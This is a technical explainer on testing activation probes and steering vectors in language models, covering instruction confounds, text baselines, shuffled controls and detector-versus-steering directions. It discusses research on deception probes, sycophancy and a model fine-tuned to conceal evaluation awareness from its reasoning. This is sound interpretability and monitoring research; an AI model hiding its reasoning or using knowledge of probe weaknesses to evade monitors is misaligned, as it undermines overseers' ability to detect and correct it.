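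### Correlations within each condition

Here are six invented prompts, three neutral and three with an instruction that induces the trait:

| Prompts | Projections | Trait scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1, 2, 3 | 12, 10, 11 | −0.5 |
| Trait-inducing | 7, 8, 9 | 82, 80, 81 | −0.5 |
| All six | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | 12, 10, 11, 82, 80, 81 | 0.96 |

Within each condition, a higher projection goes with a slightly *lower* score, but the pooled correlation is almost perfect. To see why, write the correlation as

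$$r = \frac{S_{xy}}{\sqrt{S_{xx}\,S_{yy}}}$$

where $S_{xy}$ adds up, over all prompts, the projection's distance from its mean times the score's distance from its mean, and $S_{xx}$ and $S_{yy}$ add up the squared distances. Each sum splits into a part between conditions and a part within them. The condition means lie 3 above or below the overall mean projection of 5, and 35 above or below the overall mean score of 46. The part of $S_{xy}$ between conditions is therefore $6 \times 3 \times 35 = 630$. The part within conditions is $-1$ for each condition, or $-2$ in total. Splitting the other two sums in the same way gives

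$$r = \frac{630 - 2}{\sqrt{(54 + 4)(7350 + 4)}} \approx 0.96$$

The relationship we care about contributes the $-2$, and the instruction contributes the 630.

The remedy is to report the correlation within each condition. If a study needs a single number, it can subtract each condition's mean from its projections and scores and correlate what is left, which here gives $-2/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = -0.5$. (Three prompts per condition would be far too few for a real study.)

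A projection with a low correlation within conditions may still detect the instruction. That could be enough for a monitor meant to find people who write such instructions, though searching the system prompt might work as well.

It also doesn't prove that the direction is unrelated to the trait. Prompts within one condition may differ so little that sampling noise hides the relationship. Suppose the prompts' true average scores within a condition have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the scores of responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 20. Even a perfect predictor would then have an expected correlation of only 0.24 with one response per prompt, or 0.71 with sixteen, by the formula in the previous section. This test therefore needs more responses per prompt than a pooled one, and prompts that elicit the trait to different degrees, such as questions from users who hold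 a wrong opinion more or less firmly.

### Predicting the request instead of the response

Karny and colleagues' *Neural Transparency* shows how easily reading the prompt can be confused with predicting behavior. Their interface projects activations from the end of a user's system prompt onto persona vectors and displays the result as a prediction of the chatbot's personality. But they validated the projection only against the trait level, from 1 to 5, that synthetic system prompts requested. For sycophancy, that level accounted for a little over half of the variation in the projection.

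That tests how well the projection separates conditions. To test prediction, one could take, say, the five prompts written for level 3, have the chatbot answer questions under each, and check whether the prompts with higher projections produce more sycophantic answers. Karny and colleagues also noticed that shorter prompts produced larger projections than longer ones with equivalent content, and that the values were stable only when the prompts used complete, properly punctuated sentences. Unless the chatbot's behaviour also becomes more extreme when the prompt is shorter, part of the projection reflects the form of the text.

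The same gap affects their user study, in which 80 people designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits. The predictions differed significantly from the projections for eleven of fifteen traits, with users expecting more honesty and less sycophancy. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But the study treated the projections as the right answers, so the users may have been right and the projections wrong. The platform saved the conversations, so a judge model could rate them to show which were more accurate. All 80 system prompts had the same purpose, so this would also be close to a test within one condition. Without it, it is unclear whether the somewhat higher trust reported by users who saw the projections (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale) is a good result.

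### What the words alone can predict

Even within a condition, the projection may only be picking up wording. For example, models may flatter more when the user writes "I'm sure", and the direction may respond to that phrase. To test for this, a text-only predictor can be trained on the same prompts and labels as the probe but without activations, like the word-frequency and length baselines in the study of task success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a classifier trained on the prompt's text and always guessing the most common label. The paper uses the probe's peak score across layers for this comparison, so the layer has to be chosen using other prompts.

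A weak baseline makes this test too easy to pass. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried four baselines, based on single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone. It kept the strongest, which used character sequences. A baseline can also be weak because it had too little training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-frequency classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.904 when trained on about 5,000 labelled texts but 0.836 when trained on 500.

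Text baselines can account for most of a probe's apparent success. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) had classifiers identify which of ten emotions a description expressed:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest average activation | 52.1% |
| Probe on the initial token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word frequencies | 54.6% |
| Best probe, at layer 11 | 63.6% |

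The best probe scored 54 points above chance, but predicting from word frequencies alone scored 45 points above chance. The method most like a mean difference, which assigns each description to the emotion with the nearest average activation, did slightly worse than word frequencies.

The margin can be even smaller for sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained a word-frequency classifier on the text of the responses. For Gemma-3-12B, the classifier scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, and the activation probes scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.88 and 0.84, and the probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher.

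Activations add more where meaning depends on how words combine. On sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from word frequencies, which can't account for sarcasm or phrases like "not bad". *The Point of No Return* (2026) predicts the moment in a model's reasoning when it commits to deceiving. Word frequencies predicted this at near chance, while activations carried a useful signal. One of the paper's text baselines uses all the reasoning up to that moment, so the comparison is fair. *Why2Speak* (2026) finds that activations beat a text baseline only modestly before a model reasons and substantially afterwards. However, that baseline uses only the input, so some of the later advantage may come from words the model wrote while reasoning.

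If a text-only predictor does as well as the projection, the study hasn't shown that the projection contains anything beyond the words, and the text classifier takes less compute to run as a monitor. The model may still represent the trait, because a dataset in which certain words always accompany the trait can't distinguish it from those words. Beating a word-frequency baseline doesn't show that the projection reflects anything specific to this model. Another language model given the same prompt is a much stronger baseline. He and Jiralerspong found that an older model's activations predicted a newer model's answers almost as well as the newer model's own activations did.

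### Random directions and shuffled labels

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so even a random direction can sometimes separate two sets of prompts. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They were studying evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model internally distinguishes tests from real use, in Llama-3.3-70B. Their mean-difference probe separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions with matching statistics at the same layer. Prompt length scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598.

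Nguyen and colleagues' controls are too weak to support their conclusion that the probe responds to evaluation itself and not to spurious features. They chose the probe's layer from 80 by its score on the same dataset, but didn't choose the best layer for the random directions. They also controlled only for length and special characters, and a test can look different from a chat in many other ways.

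To test the fitting procedure, the researcher shuffles the training labels, refits the probe and expects a score at chance, like the 10.6% in the emotion study. A clearly higher score suggests a fault in the procedure, such as choosing the best of many layers by their test-set scores. But a score at chance doesn't rule out the confound with the instruction, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the instructions.

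Shuffling the trait scores *within* each condition is more informative, because it preserves the effect of the instruction and breaks only the relationship between projection and response. The six-prompt example has 36 such arrangements, and all of them give a pooled correlation between 0.959 and 0.971. The observed 0.962 is therefore no evidence that the projection predicts differences between responses within a condition.

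### Prompts that mention the trait without eliciting it

A direction may also respond to the trait as a topic. *Position* (2026) tested this for deception by running probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) on honest responses that resemble deceptive ones. In some, the model was being sarcastic or playing a game of "wrong answers only". In others, it spoke as a medieval peasant, or recited or translated someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged these responses as deceptive. For sycophancy, comparable prompts would ask the model to translate a flattering letter or explain what sycophancy is. If the projection rises on these prompts but the trait score doesn't, the direction responds to the topic. It may also respond to the behaviour, so the main problem is that a monitor will raise false alarms whenever the topic comes up.

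Some researchers try to avoid the problem by leaving the instruction's tokens out of the probe's input. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does so where the system prompt tells the model whether to be honest or deceptive, since those words reveal the label. But later tokens attend to the instruction, so their activations can also carry information about it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates this with inserted responses that contain no answer that could be true or false. Probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions could still identify which instruction came before these responses. On the model's own answers in the paper's game, the same probes did not consistently rank lies above honest answers.

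A more demanding test reverses the usual correlation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates probes on datasets where the true answer tends to be the one that disobeys the instruction. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth would score well on ordinary data but have an AUROC below 0.5 on these datasets. In other datasets, the true answer tends to be improbable or to contradict what a persona believes. For a trait direction such as flattery, one could compare responses that stayed blunt despite an instruction to flatter with responses that flattered without one. If the projections are higher for the blunt responses, they reflect the instruction rather than the flattery.

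Devbunova's study of evaluation awareness crosses the two factors completely. As Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out, probes usually learn from benchmark questions and real chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. She trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way and another on all four combinations of format and purpose. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

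| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user queries | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real user queries rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly. The cue was probably the rigid template, since Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training sets, and rewriting user queries in an academic tone without a benchmark format had almost no effect.

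Devbunova does not claim that the model lacks evaluation awareness. The 94.5% counts as an error only because she labelled queries by their source, and a model could reasonably take a query rewritten as a question with four options for an exam. The second probe may have succeeded by learning to recognise the sources, since she tested it on new prompts from the same four sources, and all the conversational test items came from one dialogue dataset.

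### Transfer to new datasets

The next test is to try the probe on a new dataset from a different source. Probes often fail this test because, with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, there are many ways to separate the training data, and some depend on quirks of that dataset. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to prevent this by giving the probe far fewer dimensions.

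They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker) and a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character, as Lu and colleagues had done for the Assistant Axis, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the characters differed most. They then described each response in the test datasets by its projections onto the first three of these directions, and trained the probe on those three numbers alone. For sycophancy, they did the same with characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

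Mahadik and Skapars used five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, training probes on each and testing them on the others for the same behaviour. In most pairs of different datasets, probes on the three persona coordinates did better than probes on the full activations. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the coordinate probes sometimes did worse. We would expect this pattern if the full-activation probes relied on quirks of the dataset, though the three coordinates may also leave out some real information about the behaviour.

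The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Probes on the full activations transferred well within each cluster and poorly between them, and persona coordinates improved transfer between clusters. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because "sycophancy" covers two different behaviours, each with its own direction, rather than because the probe learned something superficial. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect distinct states in the model or result from how they built the coordinates.

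Mahadik and Skapars also combined the deceptive and sycophantic characters into a single set of coordinates, which helped many probes transfer from one behaviour to the other. The gains were largest where the full probes had been weakest. Almost any simplification might help a badly overfitting probe, so these gains should be compared with those from equally few coordinates chosen another way. They included two such controls: a random subspace and the main directions of the datasets' own activations.

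Even a probe that transfers well between datasets may partly be detecting that the model was told to deceive, because the persona coordinates come from characters the model was told to play and at least one of the deception datasets consists of lies it was told to tell. The study also averages activations over finished responses, so it shows that probes can recognise these behaviours in new settings, not that they can predict them. The main results come from one 3-billion-parameter model, with supporting results from an 8-billion-parameter one, and some test sets contain only 22 to 40 examples.

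### When the model never mentions the state

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* combines several of these checks, and the projections do badly. The study fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to include a section sign in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, and to leave any such suspicion out of its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign labels each prompt independently of the prompt's source.

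The test is close to a within-condition comparison, because every prompt has the same system prompt and the paper calculates a separate AUROC for each benchmark. Pooling the benchmarks would probably have inflated the probes' scores. The model produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, so in the pooled data a direction that only detected multiple-choice questions would have seemed to detect evaluation awareness.

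Four of the ten probes were contrastive directions. These are mean differences between prompts that state the situation outright, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The best of the ten was a mean difference of another kind, built from reasoning in which the original model had remarked that it was being tested. Just before the reasoning began, the best probe and the contrastive direction with the most prompt pairs had these AUROCs:

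| Benchmark | Contrastive direction (16 pairs) | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

The medians for all four contrastive directions were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. The 0.931 on BBH is weak evidence that the projection does more than read the prompt, because prompts in that benchmark begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. At the start of the reasoning, the same direction scored 0.427 on BBH.

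Even the best probe's 0.661 is within the range of luck. The paper also ran 12 neutral directions as controls and let each choose its layer in the same way as the probes, which Nguyen and colleagues' random directions could not do. At this position the neutral directions averaged 0.523, but their 95th percentile was 0.692. (The paper finds that percentile on each benchmark and then takes the median, so different directions may have been lucky on different benchmarks. This makes the bar somewhat high.)

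The result counts strongly against using these directions to detect unspoken evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show that the information is missing from the activations. The researchers fitted all the probes on the original model, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents evaluation. The sign also tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test (rank correlation $\tau = 0.42$), but not where it had suspected the user of evaluating it ($\tau = -0.09$). The contrastive prompts are largely about who the model is talking to, so their directions may capture suspicion of the user rather than recognition of test-like questions. The result also comes from only one model, trained with one recipe to produce an artificial signal.

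Sampling noise may explain part of the failure on EvalAwareBench. The paper labels each prompt from a single response because the overall rate of the sign is stable across repeated runs, but the rate can be stable even if different prompts receive the sign each time. On 200 prompts from this benchmark, the rate averaged 11.9% over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. If every prompt had the same 11.9% chance of receiving the sign, the standard deviation would be 2.3 points, which is not much larger. Much of the variation in the labels may therefore be chance that no probe could predict. On BBH, the standard deviation was 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 if every prompt had the same chance, so the labels there are much more consistent.

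A direction that fails to predict a behaviour may still change it. When the researchers steered the model towards evaluation along the same 16-pair direction, the share of HarmBench answers with the section sign rose from 5% to 41%.

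## Choosing a direction to steer with: why the best detector may steer badly

A direction that detects a trait poorly can still steer a model, as the evaluation direction did. This is possible because a steering direction has to change something that the later layers respond to, while a detector can use anything in the activations that accompanies the trait. Detectors work best with features that vary little for unrelated reasons. Researchers still often fit a probe and then steer with the same vector.

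### The best linear detector

Suppose that activations with and without the trait form two groups. Their means differ by $\Delta\mu$, the mean difference, and both groups have the same within-class covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that describes how much the activations in a group vary and which coordinates vary together. Projecting onto a direction $w$ puts the two means $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ apart, while the projections within each group have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. The separation in units of standard deviations is

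$$d' = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

If the projections in each group follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. (The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC compares two random cases, and both vary.) The best detector is therefore the direction with the largest $d'$.

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, we can find it by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. All coordinates are then equally noisy, so the best direction is simply the mean difference in the new units, with entries $\Delta\mu_i/\sigma_i$. To apply these weights to the original coordinates, we have to divide by $\sigma_i$ once more, which gives $\Delta\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$. With correlated coordinates, the same argument gives

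$$w_{\text{det}} \propto \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. Of all directions of length 1, the mean difference puts the two average projections furthest apart, regardless of how much the individual activations vary. The two directions are the same if the activations vary equally in every direction.

For example, let the mean difference be $(1, 1)$ and let the within-class variances be 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The detector is $(1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)$, or $(0.06, 1.00)$ at length 1. It lies almost entirely along the second axis because the group means are equally far apart on both axes but the first axis is much noisier. Projecting onto the detector gives a $d'$ of 2.06 and an AUROC of 0.93, while projecting onto the mean difference gives a $d'$ of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.75.

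If the behaviour depends only on the first axis, a push of length 1 moves the activation along that axis by 0.71 when it follows the mean difference and by 0.06 when it follows the detector. Steering with the mean difference therefore changes the behaviour about 11 times as much. If the behaviour depends only on the second axis, the detector steers better, but the gap is smaller: it moves the activation by 1.00 along that axis, compared with 0.71 for the mean difference. The means and variances don't show which axis the later layers use, so the mean difference is the safer guess in this example because it loses little if the guess is wrong.

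### Filters and patterns

Neuroimaging researchers encountered the same distinction when interpreting classifiers trained on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the recordings, while a pattern describes how strongly that signal appears in each recording channel.

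In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal, so the filter is $(1, -1)$. Its two weights are equally large, although the second channel contains no brain signal. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, because the brain signal appears only in the first channel. A surgeon who used the filter to decide where to cut could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question.

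Steering with a filter is a similar mistake. A stronger brain signal would raise the first channel and leave the second unchanged, which is the effect of adding $(1, 0)$ to the recordings. Adding $(1, -1)$ also lowers the second channel, which a stronger signal would never do.

Haufe and colleagues prove that a filter's pattern can be calculated by multiplying it by the covariance of the data, $\Sigma_x$, taken over both groups together. If a share $\pi$ of the activations have the trait, this covariance is $\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, because the gap between the means adds to the variation within the groups. Multiplying it by the best detector gives

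$$\Sigma_x \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\right)\Delta\mu$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the best detector's pattern points along the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example with equally large groups, the calculation turns the detector $(0.25, 4)$ into the pattern $(2.06, 2.06)$.

This is a good reason to try the mean difference first, but it doesn't prove that the mean difference steers best. A pattern, like any mean difference, includes whatever else differs when the trait is present, and it contains no information about what later layers do with those differences.

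Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, raise a more basic objection to steering with probes. They call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch", because a probe is a rule for turning activations into scores, whereas steering needs a displacement. The two respond differently to a change of units. If we record the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, its entry in the mean difference becomes ten times larger, as it should for a displacement, but its weight in the detector becomes ten times smaller, because the numbers it multiplies have grown.

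### Comparing directions at the same side effect

The factor of 11 in the example compares pushes of equal length, which may not be a fair comparison. If the model is more sensitive to one direction in general, a push of the same length will also disrupt it more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore compare directions at the same side effect, which they measure on neutral text:

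$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $N$ is a set of 200 sentences from Wikipedia, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's predictions for the next token after sentence $x$, without and with steering. The KL divergence measures how much steering changes those predictions, and is zero if they stay the same. They increase the steering strength along each direction until $K$ reaches the same small value, then compare the effects on the behaviour.

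Suppose that, in the example, predictions on neutral text are four times as sensitive to the first axis as to the second. For small pushes, KL divergence grows with the square of the push's strength. We could then push about 2.8 times as hard along the detector as along the mean difference for the same side effect, and the advantage of the mean difference would shrink from a factor of 11 to about 4.

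We can also work out what the best steering direction would be under this comparison. Let $g$ be the vector of the behaviour's sensitivities to each coordinate, and let the matrix $F$ describe the sensitivity of the predictions on neutral text. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along $w$, the effect is about $\alpha\, g \cdot w$ and the side effect is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, w^\top F w$. Maximising the effect for a given side effect is the same problem as maximising $d'$, with $g$ in place of $\Delta\mu$ and $F$ in place of $\Sigma$, so the answer is

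$$w_{\text{steer}} \propto F^{-1} g$$

The detector depends only on how activations vary when nobody intervenes, so it can match this direction but doesn't mathematically have to, since this direction depends only on how the model reacts to changes.

Park and colleagues derive a method with the same structure, called dual steering. They assume that a probe captures the concept correctly, then look for the activation that reaches a chosen probe score with the least KL divergence from the original predictions. For small steps, this amounts to multiplying the probe by the inverse of a matrix like $F$, calculated for the current prompt. In one example, they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs such as "maintain" towards third-person forms such as "maintains". Adding the probe directly also raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability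 straight from one verb form to the other. But their theory covers only activations that the model converts directly into probabilities, such as those after the final layer. Most steering happens in the middle layers, where activations relate to outputs in a more complicated way.

### Truthfulness and sentiment

Sadeghi and Becker's study is the most direct test of whether one direction can do both jobs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, reading and steering each at a layer a little before the middle. There were fewer examples than activation dimensions, so the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse. They therefore used a family of directions:

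$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ adjusts strongly for the covariance and gives a detector, while a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference. They measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-dimensional example, $\tau$ is 2.125 and the family looks like this:

| $\lambda$ | Direction | AUROC | Movement along the first axis |
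|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (detector) | (0.06, 1.00) | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| $\tau$ | (0.36, 0.93) | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| $10\tau$ | (0.65, 0.76) | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.75 | 0.71 |

For truthfulness, the researchers used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured the steering effect as the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured whether steering made positive words more likely than negative words after "Overall, the experience was". Both measures are based on probabilities, so a direction could score well without changing the model's answer.

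In all six combinations of model and concept, the best detectors were at or near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. The directions that steered most strongly were much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$.

For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21% of the mean difference's effect at the same $K$ in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. Across both concepts, the cosine between the probe and the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, and the probe's smaller side effect allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Given these figures, if only the part of the push along the mean difference mattered, the probe would have 33% to 38% of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness. This estimate is too high for Llama and Qwen and too low for Gemma, but it explains most of the loss.

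Gemma's mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness, yet it steered truthfulness about as strongly as Qwen's did. A researcher who discarded it because it detected poorly would have lost a useful steering direction. Persona vectors are usually mean differences too, so when monitoring shows a weak correlation between projection and trait score, the activations may still contain information about the trait that the mean difference fails to detect.

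Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were, although the two ranges partly overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not increase truthfulness. These results rule out an unlucky choice of layer, but they are weaker evidence than 60 independent confirmations because they come from only three models and two datasets, and nearby layers share much of their content.

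Detection was also a poor guide to which layer to steer. In Llama, the best AUROC for truthfulness fell only from 0.958 at layer 12 to 0.937 at layer 28, while the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.427 to 0.011. The effect on sentiment more than doubled between the same layers. A plausible explanation is that the model still carries information about truthfulness in its late layers but has too few layers left to act on it.

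The sentiment result was weaker at first. With the original texts, the best probe steered sentiment about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. But the probe had read the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the probe read the steering prompt itself. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had steered 76% to 100% as strongly as the mean difference with the original texts, but steered only 22% to 54% as strongly with matched texts. The intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

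Llama's 22% figure exaggerates the conflict between detection and steering. With matched texts, Llama's best sentiment detector moved from $\tau$ to $32\tau$, much closer to the mean difference, and it probably steered considerably better than the 22% figure suggests.

The matched control also produced a case in which the mean difference steered worse than a good detector. For truthfulness, matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt. In Gemma, this cut the effect of the mean difference by about two thirds. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$, which was among the best detectors, then steered 1.3 times as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did better still. Still, in every matched comparison, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were. This doesn't imply that the mean difference always steers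 better than the best detector, or that it is ever the best choice.

### Carrying a direction to another model

In the same study, Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of different models on neutral text, then used them to carry directions from one model to another. Probes and displacements need maps in opposite directions. To carry a displacement from model A to model B, we apply the map from A to B. To use A's probe on an activation from B, we need the map from B to A, because the activation must be converted before the probe can score it. If $M_{B\to A}$ is that map and $w_A$ is A's probe, the probe to use in B is $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$.

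Steering and detection both worked much worse under the wrong rule. When carried to the other two models by the rule for displacements, Gemma's mean difference steered them 62% to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences did. When carried by the rule for probes, it had almost no useful effect, and for truthfulness it steered slightly in the wrong direction. Probes carried from Llama and Qwen to Gemma kept at least 86% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes under the rule for probes, but at most 17% under the rule for displacements.

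### Conflicting instructions

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found another good detector that steered badly, but also found a way to steer with probes. They studied what models do when the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions about format or wording, such as answering in JSON or in plain English. Simple programs checked which instruction each response followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only about 10% of these conflicts.

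They trained three kinds of detector to predict, from the last prompt token, which side of the prompt's conflict would win. At its best layer, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.97. Logistic regression, a common way to fit a probe, reached 0.92. The plain mean difference reached 0.81, barely better than the 0.80 of a classifier given only which conflict the prompt contained and how it was worded.

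For steering, they used four of the conflicts in both directions and counted only coherent responses. That restriction was necessary, because at one setting an apparent compliance rate of 27.6% came from responses of which 98.3% were stuck in repetition. The results at layer 12 were:

| Steering direction | Coherent responses that followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ | 15.6% |
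| Logistic probe for a single conflict, strength 5 | 11% to 26% |
| Average of the four logistic probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four logistic probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |

The direction that best separated the outcomes at this layer hardly steered the model, which agrees with the truthfulness results. But Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not try steering with the plain mean difference, so we don't know whether that would have worked better. The direction that did work was an average of probes, so we shouldn't conclude that probes in general can't steer.

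Averaging the probes may improve steering because each one combines a component for following the system prompt with another specific to its conflict, such as JSON against prose. The average keeps the shared component and partly cancels the specific ones. If each probe has a cosine of 0.5 with the shared component and their remaining components are unrelated, the average of four has a cosine of about 0.76. This can't be the whole explanation, because a single probe trained on all four conflicts pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered less well. The researchers attribute this to the conflicts with the largest differences in activation dominating the pooled probe.

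The 53% is also less reliable than the detection results. Six of the eight combinations of conflict and direction exceeded 65%, while steering had little effect in the other two. Some successes may be spurious, because the program that checked verb tense counted any response without past-tense verbs as present tense. At strength 5, one steered answer passed by switching to the future tense and telling the user, "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The study steered only one model. It also did not match the directions by side effect, so some differences in the table may come from how much each direction disrupted the model.

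### Which direction to use

Sometimes the choice between a logistic probe and a mean difference hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine between them was 0.99 and 0.98 in the two models, so steering with either should give almost the same result. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. In the instruction-conflict study, however, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.07. This cosine is easy to calculate, and if it is near 1, there is little need to choose between them.

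When the directions differ, the mean difference is a sensible first choice for steering, and a covariance-adjusted probe is usually better for detection. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* suggests that logistic regression may be preferable when the two groups overlap more, since it optimises the separation between them. This is a good reason to use logistic regression to decide which tokens need steering, as the paper also does, but not to steer along its direction, which the truthfulness results suggest would often have a weaker effect.

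A few directions between the two, such as $10\tau$ and $100\tau$, are also worth testing, as is an average of directions from different versions of the task. The side effect should be held equal across directions, and the best direction should be chosen on one set of prompts before its effect is measured on another. Because the matched control changed the results so much, the texts used to extract the direction should resemble the prompts to be steered. The layer should also be chosen with a steering test. The next section covers another approach, which is to restrict a probe to directions that influence the output.

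The evidence doesn't support a stronger rule. The best direction varied with the concept, the layer and even whether the prompt included one particular instruction. Neither of the two steering comparisons tested a character trait such as sycophancy or had a judge score steered responses for the trait. A new persona vector therefore needs a steering experiment whether its AUROC is high or low.

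## Running a steering experiment with controls

A steering experiment compares a model's responses to the same prompts with and without a push along the trait direction. A strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow, so the experiment also has to show that the change depends on this particular direction. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the prompts into three sets, for extracting the direction, choosing the settings and testing.
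2. Steer at several layers and token positions on the prompts for choosing settings, and keep the best combination.
3. Sweep the strength in both signs and find the range in which the text stays coherent.
4. On the test prompts, compare steering with no steering, with random controls and with a prompt that asks for the trait.
5. Remove the direction on prompts where the unsteered model shows the trait, and check whether the trait disappears.

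### Choosing the layer, positions and strength

Extracting a steering direction doesn't take many examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed directions for 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat from samples of different sizes. Most directions from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the direction from all 500 pairs, and most from 150 pairs exceeded 0.95. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, so these figures slightly overstate the agreement.

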